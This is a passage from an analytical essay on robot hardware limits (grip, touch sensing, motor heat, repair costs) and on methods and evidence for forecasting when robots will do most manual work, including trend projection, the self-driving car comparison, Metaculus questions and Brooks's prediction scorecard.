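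Jobs that take hours, or where failures are rare and expensive, are different. Running more robots for a week can't show how a gripper performs after a year of wear. The bypass should therefore come first for tasks like sorting and packing, where T(control) could move forward by years after one or two model releases. Laundry and dishwashers may take longer, since the top-ranked general models have barely begun to manage them.

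## Limits set by hands, touch, power and repair

T(body), the date when a suitable machine exists, depends on motors, fingers, sensors and batteries, which are hard to judge from a video. When a robot drops a plate, its grip may be too weak or its policy may have put the fingers in the wrong place.

### The teleoperation test

The best way to find out whether hardware or software is limiting a robot is to have a skilled person pilot it. If the pilot succeeds, only control is missing. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event, apparently under remote control. Understanding AI (2026), Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, concludes that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software wasn't.

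In a 2025 test for the Wall Street Journal, 1X's home robot Neo slowly did household chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Notebookcheck reports that Neo took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge and had the most trouble with the door. Loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes, according to DroneXL (2025). Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes the journalist as writing that Neo spent two minutes folding a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher. For a household that doesn't mind waiting, T(body) for these chores is arguably in the past.

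Much of the slowness comes from controlling the robot remotely. In *TouchBridge* (2026), a study of teaching robots from human demonstrations, a demonstration took 81.7 seconds by teleoperation and about 12 when a person gave it directly. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) found a smaller relative gap for fine work with eye instruments, which took 111 seconds by teleoperation and 37 by hand. Practice narrowed this gap, mostly because operators stopped and started less often.

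A policy can also work faster than the pilots who taught it. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) adjusted the timing of training recordings to match the pace of the fastest demonstrators. Their robot stacked cups in 3.5 seconds instead of 6 and still succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. The time a pilot takes on a task is therefore an upper limit on how long the robot's body needs.

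A pilot's failure is harder to interpret, because the controls may be at fault. In *RealDexUMI* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one operator controlled the same robot hand through several interfaces, with ten minutes' practice on each. Using a motion-capture glove, the operator could twist off a cap but did much worse at picking up tea with tweezers. A glove whose links matched the robot's joints one for one gave the best results on both tasks. The software that turns commands into torque can also cause failures. When Moon and colleagues replaced a robot's standard joint controller with one that planned within the motors' limits, the same policy's success rate at folding a towel rose from 13% to 97%.

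A pilot's success can also make the hardware look better than it is. In *Robot Dexterity* (2024), Jenny Read, who runs a research programme on robot hands at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, objects that the human brain is remarkably good at working around a poor body. She argues that a better hand might let a much simpler program do the same job. This matters more for deciding what research to fund than for predicting what a very capable AI could do, since such an AI might also be able to work around a poor body. A bigger weakness of the test is that it usually lasts minutes, so it doesn't show whether the robot would still be working next month.

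### An AI as the pilot

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that current hardware couldn't do every human task even with perfect software. The best counterargument comes from a reader, who commented below the essay that people learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot in hours, so an AI far more capable than people should too. The reader concludes that once such an AI exists, robotics is no harder than teleoperated robotics.

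This argument seems right for any job that pilots can already do. An AI would have some advantages as a pilot, since it could read every sensor directly and would never get tired. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which is not superintelligent, has already matched experienced operators at folding shirts with a pair of industrial arms.

However, the argument doesn't establish how many jobs pilots can do. Having skilled pilots attempt a few hundred ordinary jobs on the best available robots would help answer this. The argument also assumes that the AI can react quickly, but GPT-6.2 Astra still needs ten seconds for each prediction. Better piloting also doesn't increase the number of robots or stop their motors from overheating.

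### Human and robot hands

Engineers have struggled to build a robot hand that is both strong and sensitive, as a human hand is. Inference Magazine quotes a comparison in which an average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a well-known research hand, only 4. Those robot hands are older models, but the trade-off remains. The hand of 1X's Neo robot couldn't crack a walnut, apparently because the company had chosen sensitivity over force.

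Simple grippers avoid much of the problem. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, describe a wheeled robot with two arms that costs under $15,000 to build. They considered hands with several fingers too complex to build and control, and gave each arm a two-fingered gripper with a single motor. The gripper costs under $200 and closes with a force of more than 90 newtons. If each finger presses that hard and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, friction can hold

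2 × 0.5 × 90 = 90 newtons

which is the weight of about 9 kilograms. The arm is rated for only 3, so grip strength isn't what limits this robot.

| | Human hand | Older robot hands | RealDexUMI hand, 2026 | Pixel gripper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Lifts about 20 kg | Carries 4–9 kg | Not given | Closes with over 90 newtons |
| Degrees of freedom | More than 20 | Varied | 11, six of them with motors | 1 |
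| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | 17 or 94 sensors in two examples | 200 readings from five fingertips | No touch sensors |

Jointed fingers also wear out. Brooks wrote in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* in 2025 that nobody had made any that were strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. One German company sold more than 1,000 kinds of gripper with two parallel jaws. The Engineer reports that the Shadow Robot Company spent about five years developing a tougher hand for Google DeepMind, which had found existing research hardware inadequate for machine learning. Humanoids with hands have since reached factory trials, including the one at Mercedes-Benz, but a trial puts much less wear on the fingers than years of shifts would.

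### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks argues that robots won't become dexterous by learning from video, however much of it companies collect. He says engineers already knew how to capture and prepare the data for speech recognition, image labelling and language models, the three great successes of learning from large datasets. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands. Some of these methods came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and playing back touch.

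The second part of the argument is that people depend on touch. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Nerve endings in the fingers detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, and video doesn't record those vibrations. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

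The match experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the woman did light the match despite having no practice with numb fingertips, and many robots are already at least four times slower than people. She could also still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, so the experiment didn't test vision alone. Three successes in other fields also can't prove that robots need the same kind of preparation.

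### How much touch helps

Robots can do a fair amount without touch sensors. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, policies on the Pixel robot averaged 82.0% on three household-style tasks after learning from people wearing matching grippers, and 78.7% on three others after learning from teleoperation. The gripper's soft pads bend when they press on something, and a wrist camera records the bending, which gives the robot some information about force. Physical Intelligence's robots likewise spread peanut butter and turned a key with cameras alone.

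Xu and colleagues measured the value of touch more directly. Their operators wore the robot's own hand, including its fingertip sensors, to demonstrate eight tasks about 200 times each. The researchers then put the hand on a robot arm and ran 20 trials of each task, with and without touch data.

| Task | With touch | Without touch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a cup | 100% | 90% |
| Grasp two objects in turn | 100% | 100% |
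| Insert a plug | 85% | 45% |
| Twist off a cap | 100% | 80% |
| Pick up tea with tweezers | 80% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 85% | 70% |
| Take an egg from a carton | 70% | 60% |
| Scan a package with two hands | 90% | 60% |
| Average | 88.75% | 70% |

Failures rose from 18 to 48 in 160 trials, too large an increase to be luck, although the results for individual tasks are uncertain. Touch mattered most where the hand hid the important contact from the camera, such as when plugging something in.

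The operator's glove recorded the finger positions the operator commanded, while sensors in the robot hand recorded the positions the fingers reached. When Xu and colleagues trained the policy to output the reached positions instead of the commanded ones, success fell even lower, to 51.25%, although the policy still had touch data. This is probably because many joint controllers apply more force the further a joint is from its target, so a policy that outputs only the position the finger reached will hold a plug too loosely.

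This supports Brooks in a way, because a video of a bare hand shows only where the fingers ended up. But the learning method also mattered. Another common method, which Xu and colleagues hadn't tuned extensively, succeeded only 63.75% of the time with full touch data, which was below the main method's success rate without any. Brooks is right that touch helps and that video leaves out something important, but he seems too pessimistic about how far robots can get without touch.

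Robots may not need anything like 17,000 receptors either. ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) describes TACTO, an electronic skin for robot fingertips made by the company Touchlab. A robot wearing it, with an AI model interpreting the signals, kept hold of a piece of melting ice. Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, says the experiment suggested that detecting slip may not require very elaborate hardware. Rich Walker, Shadow's director, suggests a harder benchmark, reliably unscrewing lids of many sizes and materials, whereas Xu and colleagues' test always used the same cap.

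### Batteries and heat

A humanoid's battery typically holds 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, according to VerWey. To last an eight-hour shift on one charge, the robot would have to draw no more than 250 to 500 watts on average. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that Neo runs for four hours. A short battery life is inconvenient but rarely rules a robot out, because one that works for four hours and charges for two still works 16 hours a day. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can run on mains power instead.

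Overheating motors can stop a robot within minutes. An electric motor's turning force rises in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. A motor holding twice the load therefore produces four times the heat, even if the joint isn't moving. This is why crouching is so hard on a humanoid's leg motors. In 2025, researchers teleoperating a humanoid found that its motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when it crouched.

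The Unitree G1 has improved. Understanding AI cites an analyst who says that a year or two ago it could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes, then needed 30 to 60 minutes to cool. Operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. The share of time it can spend working is

work ÷ (work + rest)

which has risen from at most 14% to between 33% and 60%. The G1 is a cheap robot, and others may cope better. Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour without stopping.

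### Breakdowns and repairs

A robot can pass every short test and still be too unreliable to buy. Agility Robotics found that a few of its humanoids had started to collapse when they crouched, though they worked normally if they stood up again. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, because a circuit board in the leg had been flexing until crouching pulled a cable loose.

The effect on cost is easy to estimate:

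cost per hour = price ÷ working life + cost of a repair ÷ hours between failures

Neo's price of $20,000 comes to $2 an hour if the robot works for 10,000 hours. If each repair costs $1,000, repairs add $10 an hour when the robot breaks down every 100 hours, but only 50 cents when it breaks down every 2,000 hours. At the lower reliability, the purchase price is less than a fifth of the combined cost of purchase and repairs.

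iFixit lists Neo's specifications as 2 million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load, presumably before a part needs replacing. A part that moves once every ten seconds for 20 hours a day would reach 2 million cycles in about nine months. At triple load, it would last two weeks.

### Whether bodies or control are the bigger problem

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee argues that energy use, reliability and repair costs will determine whether humanoid robots are useful. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He points to Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They seemed to work well six years ago but still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough, and suspects that maintenance, reliability and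 thin profit margins slowed their spread.

Cotra thinks control is more likely to be the weaker part, as it was for self-driving cars. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and if AI could operate those bodies well, many of them would become useful at once. But she isn't certain, and she wants to know why robots lack good hands, and whether someone could build a great one for $100 million or nobody knows how.

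Most of the evidence from short tasks supports Cotra. Pilots can do chores that the robot can't do alone, and a better controller took towel folding from 13% to 97% without any change to the arm. Lee has the better argument about work that goes on for months, especially for robots with legs and jointed fingers. That argument will get stronger as control improves, because more robots will be worth running all day, and worn joints and hot motors will cause a larger share of failures.

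Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra would push her forecast back if general-purpose robot control stagnated. Lee would bring his forward if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if their hands were still poor, or if their cost and ease of repair improved faster than he expects.

### How much AI could speed up hardware research

Capable AI could bring T(body) forward by helping to invent better parts. ARIA's programme illustrates the work involved. It has £94 million, according to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*, and funds teams working on electronic skins, artificial muscles, simulators and automated design.

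Design and simulation are the easiest steps to shorten. Vsim, one of the funded companies, says in ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on* that its simulator cuts the time needed to train a robot on a task from hours to minutes. An AI could use such a tool to compare thousands of finger shapes overnight. It could also suggest new materials or work out where to put sensors so the wiring doesn't get in the way.

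Robot parts are slow to build and test. Artimus Robotics makes artificial muscles that combine electrostatic and hydraulic forces. It has raised their force for a given weight tenfold since its project began, and is now trying to speed up some slow manufacturing steps. A soft touch-sensing skin that works well in the laboratory may wear out or give inconsistent readings after repeated contact. Inference Magazine points out that a simulation is an imperfect substitute for a month of intense use.

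Testing a finger for wear over 2 million movements takes 23 days at one movement a second. Testing a hundred fingers at once would reveal rare faults sooner, but each finger would still take 23 days. Engineers can raise the load to wear parts out faster, though a part may then fail in a different way than it would in ordinary use. Agility's cable, for example, came loose because a board had flexed over thousands of ordinary steps.

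Suppose a new finger takes three months to design, one to build and two to test, and engineers need five rounds to get it right, so the project takes 30 months. If AI cut the design stage to a day, the project would still take about 15 months. If better simulation also cut the number of rounds from five to two, it would take about six. These figures are invented, but they show why an AI that reduces the number of rounds could help more than one that only speeds up design.

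The quickest improvements may come from avoiding difficult parts. Tao and colleagues replaced legs with wheels and fingers with a gripper, and used a lifting column that stays in place if the power fails. An AI could look for similar shortcuts in thousands of jobs, and many of those shortcuts would need no new artificial muscles or skins. Robots would still need better fingers for jobs such as threading a cable through a cramped machine.

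## Forecasting when robots will do most manual work

Forecasts of when robots will take over manual work range from a few years to never, partly because they describe different events. A usable forecast has to specify which tasks robots will do, how reliably, at what cost and in what numbers.

One workable definition is that robots do half of the world's paid physical work, cost no more than people, and fail so rarely that one attendant can look after 20 of them. The forecast date depends on each of these conditions. Understanding AI notes that the most impressive demonstrations of 2026 involve tasks that take people a few minutes, while manual workers also do jobs that take hours, such as rebuilding engines and fitting kitchens. It also reports that a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half of the total cost of deploying it, so a forecast based only on purchase prices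 will be too early.

The number of robots matters as much as what they can do. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, write that billions of people do physical work. If two billion do it full time, and each robot works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, replacing half of those people would take about 1.2 billion robots. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Robots could therefore become capable of most manual work many years before they do most of it.

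Some forecasts that seem to be about software also include robots. A popular question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, is about when the first general AI system will arrive. According to the wording in Longterm Wiki, the system must have general robotic capabilities and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which it has to convince judges that it is human.

### Projecting a trend

The simplest method is to measure how fast robots have been improving and assume they will continue at that pace. This doesn't require a theory of why they improve, but the answer depends heavily on which period and measure the forecaster picks.

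For example, Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of its trials in unfamiliar homes. Suppose a useful home robot needs to succeed 99% of the time. In odds, the improvement is

(99 ÷ 1) ÷ (56 ÷ 44) ≈ 78

The odds therefore have to double about 6.3 times (2^6.3 ≈ 78). Playground gives three rates of improvement for the best policy in its index of robot benchmarks.

| Pace of improvement in the odds | Period | Time to go from 56% to 99% |
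|---|---|---|
| Doubling every five weeks | Since September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Doubling every five months | Two years to November 2026 | About 2 years 7 months |
| 2.4 times a year | August 2025 to August 2026 | About 5 years |

None of these is a forecast for home robots. The example shows how much the method's results depend on the chosen period, and the index measures the odds that one policy outscores another, not the odds that a robot finishes a chore.

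At the five-week pace, the comparison odds would rise more than a thousandfold in a year. But over the same period, Playground expects the best general AI model to go from finishing one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark to nine in ten, which is only an 81-fold rise in the odds of success. At that rate, going from 56% to 99% would take about a year instead of seven months.

Progress would probably be even slower in homes, where new problems keep coming up that aren't on a benchmark's fixed list of tasks. The last few failures are likely to involve the rarest of these problems. Helix 2.5 is also a dedicated robot policy, and such policies have stayed on the slower trend.

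Progress can also speed up or slow down suddenly. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leading policy's odds then rose 21-fold in three months. A forecaster who extended the flat trend in August would have predicted that robots would never master precise work.

Self-driving cars are a contrasting case. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%. That is a 101-fold improvement in the odds of handling a case correctly, not much more than in the Helix example, but it proved very hard to predict how long it would take.

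Longer records would make trends more trustworthy. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards, partly because running a benchmark is expensive.

### Self-driving cars and delivery robots as a guide

Another method is to ask how long similar projects took. Forecasters call these projects a reference class, and for robots the usual choice is self-driving cars. Understanding AI quotes two roboticists, Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, who think learning for robotic manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015.

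The promises of that period were far too optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of the Google project that became Waymo, said his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't. A year later, Ford said it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. By August 2026, Waymo was running robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody could buy a fully self-driving car. If robots that handle objects follow the same timetable from 2026, they will reach a similarly limited level of deployment in 2037.

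Waymo's cars also still need people for more than shutting their doors. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists customer agents and remote staff who can, for example, tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put traffic lights out across much of the city, with perhaps 1,000 Waymo cars on the road. The cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to cross, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A fleet with one attendant for every 20 robots could have the same problem, because a power cut or a bad software update would affect all the robots at once.

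Starship's delivery robots are in some ways a more discouraging example, because their job is so simple. Six years ago, Lee watched one deliver lunches at George Mason University at four miles an hour, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but more slowly than he expected. Brooks adds that food delivery robots generally involve at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. The customer would have had to take the food from a human courier too.

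These cases apply only partly to robots now. A robot that drops a box is less likely to kill someone than a car that runs a red light, and a warehouse owner can try a robot without a city's permission. Today's developers can also use general AI models that follow instructions and write control programs, which Urmson's team didn't have. But self-driving companies could start with cars that factories already made by the million. Developers of humanoids have to improve the body, the way it is manufactured, and the software, and they want the robot to do many different jobs.

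Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology get into a deployed robot less than ten years after a laboratory demonstration. He adds in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas usually take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration.

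Progress in robotics has recently been faster than it was for robotaxis. Google built the first vision-language-action model in 2023, and by November 2026 one was controlling a humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines, though only in a trial. Self-driving vehicles also spread much faster in mines than in cities. The history of robotaxis is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly robots will spread in homes and public places, but they will probably spread faster in workplaces that can keep people away from the machines.

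### Multiplying the chances of each step

A forecaster can also list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. Their ten steps were:

| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
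| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
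| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of good robots at 60% because, although basic tasks remained unsolved after decades of effort, robotics was improving and advanced AI would probably speed it up. Even if good robots were certain, their overall estimate would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

A list like this makes the forecaster name each obstacle, and readers can put in their own numbers. It goes wrong if the forecaster treats connected steps as separate. Suppose robots need five advances by 2036, and there is a 50% chance that AI will be doing most robotics research by then. If it is, each advance is 90% likely, and if it isn't, each is 30% likely. Taken alone, each advance has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of those gives about 8%. The correct answer is

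0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%

Simply multiplying the probabilities is wrong because one success is a sign that AI is doing the research, which makes the other successes more likely. After the first advance, the chance of the second rises to 75%, and after the first four, the chance of the fifth is 89%. Multiplying works only if each probability is the chance of that advance given that all the earlier ones have happened.

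Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this problem. For example, they assumed that a world close to such powerful AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. They also thought such a world would face a higher risk of war and regulation, so connections between steps don't always make the outcome more likely.

Still, 60% for robots seems low if AI can already learn faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour to run. An AI like that could pilot existing robots and help design better ones. Raising the figure to 90% would bring the total to only 0.6%, so the change hardly affects their conclusion, but it matters a lot for a forecast about robots.

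Chains of steps can also leave out alternative routes. A factory that can't get a robot to fasten a clip might redesign the product to snap together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that their steps are general enough to avoid this mistake. They are probably right for their overall question, but a forecast for a particular kind of robot should allow for other ways to get the work done.

### Cotra's and Lee's dates

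Many forecasts are one person's considered judgement. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

These dates are for AI that can survive and grow without people, not for robots doing most manual work. Self-sufficiency is harder in one way, because machines have to do every indispensable task, but it covers a narrower range of work, because AI systems don't need haircuts or nursing. Lee expects 95% to 99% automation first, which could easily count as robots doing most manual work, so his forecast is compatible with robots reaching that point decades before his median date for self-sufficiency.

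Cotra's forecast also includes a route that doesn't depend on humanoids. She thinks superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Part of the probability in her forecast therefore comes from scenarios where ordinary robots never become very good.

Part of the disagreement is about how closely robots' success at one remaining task is tied to their success at others. Suppose self-sufficiency requires 1,000 tasks, and robots have a 99.9% chance of being able to do each one by 2036. If the tasks are independent, the chance that robots can do all of them is only 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If robots will be able to do either all of the tasks or none, it is 99.9%. Lee's scattered leftover jobs are closer to independent tasks, while Cotra's general-purpose robots would tend to master many tasks together.

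They also disagree about delays after the technology is ready. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Lee expects much longer delays, based on his experience with Starship and Waymo.

### Robots in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI becomes far more capable than people by 2028. In one ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones where an AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers build factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. This robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow faster.

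In the other ending, an AI company starts converting car factories to build robots. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a tenth of its car factories might make 100,000 robots a month.

Even a million robots a month is only 12 million a year, or 1% of the 1.2 billion in the definition above. If production doubled every year from the end of 2028, the total would reach 1.2 billion in early 2035. In the story, by late 2029 people realise they are obsolete, so either production grows much faster than doubling every year or each robot does far more work than today's robots can.

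The dates for robots in *AI 2027* depend on the dates for AI. If superhuman AI arrived in 2032 instead, production of a million robots a month would presumably come about four years later. A detailed scenario is useful for checking whether a series of events makes sense, but each added detail makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as written.

### Forecasting questions and surveys

Epoch AI launched a series of robotics questions with Metaculus in April 2026. The table includes Metaculus questions about abilities and investment, with the latest available values.

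| What has to happen | Estimate | Forecasters | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on sale can build a personal computer on their own | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| Someone develops a reliable, general household robot | April 2032 | 53 | Late 2025 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 | December 2026 |
| A robot on sale can safely change a baby's nappy unassisted | July 2041 | 18 | October 2025 |
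| A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video costs under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 | 112 | July 2026 |
| Someone launches a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing | 80% before 2031 | 31 | December 2026 |

Forecasters expect a robot that can build a house nine years before one that can change a nappy, but the two questions have different criteria. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) requires a product that the public can buy and that is safe to use on a baby, while the house question requires only that robots be able to do the work. The two estimates also come from small groups and were made more than a year apart, so the gap could shrink if the same people answered both questions today.

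Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is the most useful question for checking progress, because the task is specific. In June 2026, forecasters estimated that this was about four years away. As of February, no robot had even tried to wire a whole computer, so they expect commercially available robots to go from no attempts to complete success in less than five years.

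Opinion is moving towards earlier dates. In late 2025, the page for Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) gave the $20,000 robot a 50% chance. By July 2026, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave it 74%. In August, Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI announced one that could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. The humanoid Neo already costs $20,000, so 74% now looks too low. But a robot could fit the question's description and still make frequent mistakes.

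The medians are also very uncertain. The range is March 2029 to December 2037 for the household robot and 2033 to 2061 for changing a nappy.

AI researchers' forecasts can vary widely with the wording of the question. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Both questions cover physical work, but they are about whether full automation would be possible, not whether enough robots would have been built.

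### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has one of the longest public records of forecasts about robots. He published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Many give a date before which something won't happen. For example, he predicted that dexterous robot hands wouldn't be generally available before 2030. He also predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home wouldn't be sold before 2030 or be affordable before 2035.

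In mid-2026, Brooks marked two of his robot predictions as correct, 18 months before their deadline. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and no deployed robot would carry parcels from a vehicle to inside the front door. He sees little sign of progress on either. He also expects to be right that driverless taxis won't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, since Waymo would have to expand fivefold in 2027.

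Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well and that, if anything, he was a little too optimistic. However, a prediction that something won't happen before a certain date is fairly easy to get right, since "not before 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028 or 2090. His record is good evidence against the people who promised driverless taxis everywhere by 2021, but it doesn't help much in estimating when robots will be able to do most manual work.

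In a newer, bolder prediction, Brooks expects the dexterity of deployable robots to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he accepts that it may improve markedly. Some of his evidence is already out of date. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids hadn't demonstrated any practical work, and in mid-2026 he described the homes in their videos as movie sets. Since then, Figure's robot has done chores in 30 rented homes and another humanoid has sorted parts for Mercedes-Benz. These results don't show that robot hands will match human hands by 2036, but they make it riskier to assume that progress will stay slow.

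### Which forecasts were too fast and which too slow

Forecasts have often put a robot's first success at a task too late and its widespread use too early. Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, completed most of Benjie Holson's household challenges far sooner than he had expected. The dates that Urmson, Ford and Lyft predicted for everyday use of self-driving cars were all much too early, and Lee made the same mistake about Starship.

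An earlier survey by Grace and colleagues fits this pattern only partly, because AI researchers underestimated progress in running and overestimated progress in folding laundry. In 2016, the median researcher expected it to take about 12 years for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres. Honor's robot beat the human half-marathon record after ten years. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in under six years. After ten years, robots can fold many kinds of clothes but are usually much slower than people.

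One surprise doesn't mean the next will come as quickly. Holson set harder challenges in January 2026, including hammering a nail and catching an egg. By late August, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

A forecast of how well robots will work can be right even when a forecast of investment in them is wrong, and vice versa. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* concludes that its forecast was right about the product but wrong about investment. Investment in humanoids roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, even though few of them did useful work.

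The heads of robot companies also disagree with one another. Brooks cites one who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, but Brooks says no technology has ever spread that fast. Fortune's *Home robots* reports that the head of another company, known for its backflipping robots, thinks robots are still years from a "ChatGPT moment", even after the company's shares rose 460%.

These examples aren't a random sample, since people tend to remember the forecasts that went badly wrong. But there is good reason to expect the same pattern again, because a robot can do a job once without the reliable software, durable parts, low repair costs and large factories that widespread use requires. A forecaster who sees a robot do a new job on video should allow several more years before robots commonly do it. Some of that time goes to testing and building factories, and companies could shorten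 it by spending more.

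## How capable AI would change investment in robots

How much companies spend on robots depends on what they expect the robots to earn. Very capable AI could raise those earnings a great deal, even before it made the robots any better. The reason is that thinking and physical work are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, just as cheap flights make a beach hotel more valuable. The argument has five steps:

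1. Producing most things takes both thinking and physical work, and neither can easily replace the other.
2. AI makes thinking far cheaper.
3. Physical work stays scarce, so an extra hour of it becomes more valuable.
4. Robots are a good way to supply more of it.
5. Investors and employers notice this, so they put more money into robots.

### Why cheap thinking makes physical work more valuable

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which processes information, and a physical sector. In their model, if the physical input stays fixed, each addition of AI raises output by less than the one before, until output stops rising. The limit would disappear if information could entirely replace physical production. Kording, a computer scientist, told Penn Today that information won't replace physical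 production while people live in the real world, because "we kind of need actual stuff".

The size of the effect depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works through an example with this formula:

output = √(thinking × physical work)

A stricter formula makes replacement harder:

output = 2 × thinking × physical work ÷ (thinking + physical work)

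Both give an output of 1 when each input is 1. The table shows what happens when thinking becomes a hundred times more plentiful.

| Replacement | Amount of physical work | Output | Value of an extra hour of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Unchanged | 10 times today's | 10 times today's |
| Easier | Doubled | 14 times | 7 times |
| Harder | Unchanged | 2 times | 3.9 times |
| Harder | Doubled | 3.9 times | 3.8 times |

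Physical work becomes more valuable in every row. Under the stricter formula, the gain can't exceed fourfold however good AI becomes, but it hardly shrinks as robots do more physical work. A robot maker might prefer this case because the millionth robot would be worth almost as much as the first.

Bara also shows how large the reward for replacing physical workers could be. If some essential physical work stays human, the workers who do it keep a fixed share of all income, which is half in the example. The example's dates are much less useful. Computers take over physical work after 92 years, assuming that an hour of it needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of office work and that computing grows by about 22% a year. If computing doubled every year instead, this would take 27 years. The ten-million-fold assumption also fits poorly with the fact that robots already fold towels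 commercially.

### People and specialised machines as alternatives

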